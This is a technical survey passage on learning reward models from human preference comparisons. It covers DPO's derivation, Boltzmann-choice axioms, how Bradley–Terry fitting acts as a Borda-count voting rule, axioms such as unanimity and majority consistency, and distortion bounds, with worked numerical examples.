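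The argument that sensible explanations are long is informal, and all these comparisons depend on using a reasonable programming language. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion that we need something other than behavior to determine what counts as a mistake. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, since each explanation already covers everything the person would do.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming a particular planner. It assumes that choices are more reliable when the difference in score is larger, and that they are never systematically wrong. That excludes the chess player who wants to lose. It also means that if an annotator keeps choosing the longer answer because it looks more accurate, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

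### Which ambiguities matter

A designer doesn't always need to know the reward exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. It is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data also lead to the same result in the intended use.

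They worked out what different kinds of data reveal when there is an unlimited amount of it and the assumed model of the person is correct:

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry choices between fragments of behavior of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs | Also rewards for unreachable events, and changes that shift every run's total equally |
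| Error-free choices between fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything but their order |
| The best policy | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |

Comparisons reveal more about how much outcomes are worth when the annotator sometimes makes mistakes. The delivery robot's operator valued arrival today at 1, tomorrow at 0.7 and loss at 0. An annotator who always picks the better of two outcomes would make the same choices if tomorrow were worth 0.2. Those choices therefore don't determine which route is better, since the back road scores 0.85 if tomorrow is worth 0.7 and 0.6 if it is worth 0.2, while the highway scores 0.8 either way. If the annotator instead makes errors at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their frequency shows how close the outcomes are in value.

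Most of these ambiguities do no harm if the designer only wants the best policy for the environment where the data came from. Error-free choices are an exception, for the reason just given. The ambiguities are more dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to a garage or a garden, each half the time, and we learn from behavior that the action is worth 5 on average. The garage might be worth 10 and the garden 0, or the other way around. If the action leads to the garage 90% of the time in the new environment, it is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, behavior in the old environment places no limit on the learned value of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

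### Whether comparisons reveal strength of preference

Language models face a version of this difficulty even when their environment doesn't change, because training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which answer is better can always find the model its developer would prefer.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another about the second. Both would label every pair of answers identically, so the algorithm receives the same data from each and must choose the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. For example, if one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 to the developer, and the other improves the wording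 of two answers, worth 0.2 each, a count of wins favors the second model two to one.

A defender of Bradley–Terry could answer that how consistently people choose shows how strong their preference is, as in Skalse and colleagues' results. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people will choose the answer without an obvious spelling error, or the one without dangerous advice, nearly 100% of the time, so consistency doesn't show which preference is stronger. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. The first problem is more serious because more data wouldn't fix it. It also arises when developers average users' utilities on this scale.

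Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which took annotators about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In a simplified experiment with 401 cases, where annotators could also compare whole models directly, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, while training on ordinary comparisons did so 83% of the time. In full training on the real data, the two methods favored the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but training on the amounts did better on answers that people would pay more to improve and worse on style. The amounts were hypothetical, and treating them as utilities assumes that a dollar is worth the same for every prompt.

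### From a reward to a policy and back

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the clearest case of a representation result that became an algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

In ordinary RLHF, the developer wants high scores but also wants the new policy π to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage, because the scores are reliable only for familiar kinds of output. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximize the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of

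r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Substituting this into the quantity we want to maximize gives the average of β·log(π*(y)/π(y)) plus the constant β·log Z. That average is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

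The second formula also works in reverse, by recovering the reward from the policy. The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over every possible output. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

P(A over B) = σ(β·log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β·log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)))

DPO adjusts the language model until this formula fits the comparisons as well as possible, without training a reward model or using reinforcement learning.

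Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two answers, A and B, with probability 50% each. After training, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The implied rewards, leaving out the term that cancels, are

A: ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47

B: ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92

The gap is 1.39, or ln 4, so the odds of preferring A are 4 to 1 and the predicted preference is 80%. This matches the policy's own 80% only because β = 1 and the starting point is even. With β = 0.1, a policy that represents the same 80% preference must favor A by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

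Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality. Two rewards lead to the same choices and the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and each family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one of the form β·log(π/π_ref). Conversely, any policy that gives every output some chance is the best one for a reward of this form. On its own, the converse is no more informative than Shah's construction. It becomes useful because the Bradley–Terry model ties the reward to data, and the data rule out most policies.

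The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary RLHF. The derivation is now standard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* repeats it in the same form.

### What the equivalence hides

The equivalence applies to the exact best solution for a known reward. Many solutions can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, so the two procedures can end up with different ones.

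Suppose the reference model gives A and B with probability 40% each and a third answer, C, with probability 20%. People have compared only A and B. With β = 1, both of these policies imply a gap of ln 4 between A and B, so they fit the comparisons equally well:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Policy 1 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Policy 2 almost always gives answer C, which nobody has judged. A separate reward model's score for C would also be a guess, but the developer could check it and collect new comparisons before training a policy on it. With DPO, the guess is already part of the policy by the time the developer can check it.

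A single comparison also makes β, the parameter meant to keep the policy near the reference, ineffective. If someone compares A and B once and picks A, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, so the best solution never produces B, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model has the same tendency, but developers can limit its scores before they train the policy, as Huang and colleagues do.

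Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward model, and whether it exploits errors in the implied reward. Their first test of generalization was encouraging. When they moved from forum posts to news articles, DPO's summaries still had a higher win rate than ordinary RLHF's, 36% to 26%. But an average can hide losses on individual examples. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the fit improved overall but got worse for 27% of them.

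### Axioms for choosing at random

The formula for π* gives better outputs exponentially higher probability. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same rule, without a reference policy, as a standard model of random choice. This Boltzmann or softmax policy gives an action a with value Q(a) a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/β). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, July 2026) supplies axioms for the policy through a representation theorem.

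The rule seems to conflict with expected utility. It maximizes average value plus a bonus for randomness, so with β = 1, a choice between two actions worth 10 each is worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69. But the independence axiom implies that any mixture of two things worth 10 is also worth 10. Pitis resolves this by applying the VNM axioms only to chance events in the environment, and other axioms to the agent's own choices. A coin flip between the two actions is still worth 10, and the extra 0.69 is the value of the agent making the choice itself.

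The main axiom for choices is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions may depend only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. Let ψ(d) be this ratio for a difference of d. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

Only an exponential function satisfies this condition while making better actions more probable. A related axiom fixes the bonus by requiring an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain why choosing should have value.

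The theorem does exclude designs that engineers use. One common design takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action otherwise. Adding an irrelevant action changes how strongly this design favors one existing action over another, which the axiom forbids. But the proof needs at least three actions. With two, any increasing curve satisfies the axiom, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve for a person who only compares pairs. The axioms don't determine β either. Doubling both β and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so tuning the two separately is redundant.

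Sometimes the designer should reject the axiom. Suppose a language model has eleven equally good answers to choose from, and ten of them word the same idea differently while the eleventh expresses another idea. The Boltzmann policy gives each answer the same probability, so the model produces the first idea 91% of the time and the second 9%, only because the first has more wordings. Economists handle such cases by grouping similar options, choosing a group and then choosing within it. Pitis suggests doing the same in RLHF and knows of no one who has tried it.

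## One reward model for many people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to them. If the annotators want different things, the fit has to resolve their disagreements, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### Borda count

In Borda count, a voting rule, an option scores one point each time a voter prefers it to a rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs in the same order as Borda count. They assume unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

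Suppose three people rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B comes first, although three of the five people prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with colors and calls the result counterintuitive. One argument for B is that everybody ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count favors broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics of Borda count reply that this rewards blandness.

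The fit is best when each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The best-fitting scores must therefore follow the order of the actual averages, which is the Borda order. Here those scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. They predict that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, which averages 60%. This matches A's actual average, although A actually wins 60% of the time against each rival.

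### Choices that change the winner

Without C in the comparisons, A would beat B by 3 to 2. More generally, if developers draw both outputs in each pair independently from a pool, the fitted reward model ranks outputs by their average win rate against the pool. In the example, A comes first whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the pool. So if the pool contains three versions of A, three of B and one of C, and people choose evenly between versions of the same output, the versions of A rank first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

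Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outputs with many near-copies. The designer must then decide which outputs count as near-copies.

Many developers also replace the annotators' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, treating disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats both rivals, so it now comes first.

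Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 4 and C's rises to 5, so A wins with 6.

### What the reward model doesn't know

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. In their example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions could mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users don't need the aid and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out.

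Under Harsanyi's theorem, the system should maximize a weighted sum of utilities, and equal weights would favor mentioning the grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. They also show that, under mild conditions, ordinary fitting does recover the ranking if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every output. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous.

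Annotators' instructions can also be hidden context. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The team trained an ordinary reward model on both kinds of data without marking which was which. The model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving one. The team's alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and the range is wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

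### Axioms for reward models

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, start from a restriction that the Borda result leaves out. A real reward model can't score each output separately, because it has to score new outputs too. In their setting, a language model turns every output into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Fitting chooses only the weights. They test methods against two main axioms:

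- Unanimity, which they call Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one output to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences put all the outputs in a consistent order, and some weights produce that order, then the fitted reward produces it too.

Bradley–Terry fitting violates both, as do similar methods that minimize a convex loss, meaning a penalty for disagreeing with annotators that grows at least in proportion to the disagreement. They do so even if the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking and each ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

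Borda count already violates the majority axiom, as the example with A, B and C shows. The failure of unanimity is more surprising, since Borda count always respects unanimous preferences. This failure happens because all outputs share the same weights.

Suppose ten annotators all like clarity. Six of them like detail equally, and the other four dislike it equally. They compare two answers to each of three prompts:

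| Prompt | First answer's lead in detail | First answer's lead in clarity | Annotators who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 80 | −40 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 10 of 10 |

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.00475 and clarity a weight of about 0.00195. For the third prompt, the first answer's lead in reward is therefore

−2 × 0.00475 + 3 × 0.00195 ≈ −0.004

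so the answer that all ten annotators prefer gets the lower reward. Equal positive weights would have agreed with the majority on every prompt. But the vote was 6 to 4 on the first two prompts whether the more detailed answer was clearer or not, which suggests that clarity hardly matters. The third prompt is evidence that it does matter, but the two answers are so similar that fitting this vote better would barely reduce the total loss.

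### Other models, other data and another rule

A more flexible reward model does not guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for larger networks.

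They also show that linear rewards respect unanimity with ideal data, in which the differences between compared outputs point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. In the example, rescaling the three differences to the same length is enough to get the third prompt right. But the new fit prefers the second answer to prompt 2, against a six-to-four majority. Majority consistency can fail even with Hollender and Kraiczy's ideal data.

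Ge and colleagues change the voting rule instead. Fitting to majority votes restores majority consistency, but they prove that no rule that uses only the winner of each vote can guarantee unanimity when rewards are linear. Their rule, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, therefore requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Among the outputs that some permitted weights could rank first, it chooses the one that beats the most rivals by majority. It fills each later place the same way, using linear programming to check which choices are possible. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also guarantees first place to any output that most annotators rank first, and a winner that gains support stays in first place.

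This work, unlike Shah's construction, constrains design because the developer fixes the features and the form of the reward before seeing anyone's choices. Within those limits, methods that developers use fail conditions they may care about, but a method they could build satisfies those conditions.

### A test on real rankings

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their rule also requires weights that respect every unanimous preference, and returns nothing if none exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proposes a method that always returns weights. The method first sets aside some majority preferences where they form cycles, then penalizes the reward for each unanimous or remaining majority preference it gets wrong.

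The test used data from an experiment in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements about a topic. When fitted to 500 topics at a time, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences, while the new method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. However, the errors were counted on the same rankings used for fitting, and the new method directly targets those errors. The results therefore show that much better weights exist for these statements, but not that those weights would work on new statements or produce a better chatbot.

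In their survey, Halpern and colleagues name no deployed system whose developers chose an aggregation rule because of the axioms it satisfies. Developers do use majority votes, but to remove noise.

### How much average utility is lost

Another way to judge a method is by how satisfied users are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

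They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to an individual Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliable the choices are. At β = 5, a user who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited users, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

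which is about 2.53 at β = 5. To see why, suppose about 20% of users value output A at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A. The majority picks A's rival only 62% of the time, because the difference matters little to them. Overall, every pair splits evenly, so no method can tell which output is A. But A has an average utility of 0.20, and every other output has 0.08. If there are many outputs, any method will usually miss A and lose a factor of about 2.5.

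Gölz and colleagues compared this limit with what existing methods guarantee:

| Method | Distortion at β = 5 if the policy can change freely | If it must stay near a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with β |

For large β, the limit for any method is about β/2, while RLHF's distortion is at least about β.

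The exponential losses occur when annotators mostly compare outputs that the policy can almost never produce. Suppose β = 10 and one user in a thousand values B at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is then about 100 times B's. But B beats C about 0.10% of the time, while A beats C only about 0.06% of the time. If almost every comparison includes C, the fitted reward model gives B a higher reward than A. A policy that must stay close to a reference policy that almost never produces C will then choose B over A. Nash learning avoids this because the policies it compares must all stay close to the same reference policy.

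These are worst-case bounds. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's losses can get when the compared outputs come from the reference policy. The bounds also assume that different people's utilities share a scale.

### Whether the axioms fit the task

Whether a reward model should obey voting axioms depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority because they represent the public. If annotators are checking arithmetic, a disagreement means somebody made a mistake, and the aim is to find the right answer. Ge and colleagues accept that standard fitting is suitable when people give noisy reports of a common truth, and recommend axioms when people legitimately disagree.

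Unanimity is hard to object to but rarely applies, because large groups of annotators seldom agree completely. Halpern and colleagues reply that a method violating unanimity ignores the strongest possible evidence of agreement.

Majority consistency is more controversial. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% want another, it gives the 51% everything, and a shift of two percentage points reverses the result. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that developers may prefer a compromise between the two groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for policies that reflect groups in proportion to their size, and its rules violate majority consistency except in a limiting case.

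Elections also differ from reward modeling, as *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses. In an election, voters rank the candidates who can win, whereas a reward model must score outputs that nobody has compared. Even if the reward model satisfies an axiom, the policy trained on it may not.

### Responses to the impossibility results

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimity, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Borda count violates the last condition, which is why C affected the ranking of A and B.

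Majority voting has a different problem, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle. If three people rank three outputs ABC, BCA, and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. Real preferences are not random, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in practice.

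Arrow's theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design loss functions that correspond to different voting rules, and they work out which axioms each satisfies so that developers can choose deliberately. Nash learning handles cycles by randomizing. Developers can also collect more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to reveal the mix of preferences in the population.

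Another option is to give different groups different policies. If half the users value only A and half value only B, any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that depends on the user's group can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for groups that may overlap and tests it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for reliable choosers.

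Some developers write down principles instead of relying on annotators' unguided preferences. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a list of principles guides the comparisons between outputs. But people still have to agree on the list and decide what to do when its principles conflict, so Halpern and colleagues argue that the aggregation problem reappears in choosing and applying the principles.

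Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Unanimous votes should be much more common among a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than among a crowd of annotators. A reward model fitted to those votes could still give a higher score to an answer that is worse by every principle.
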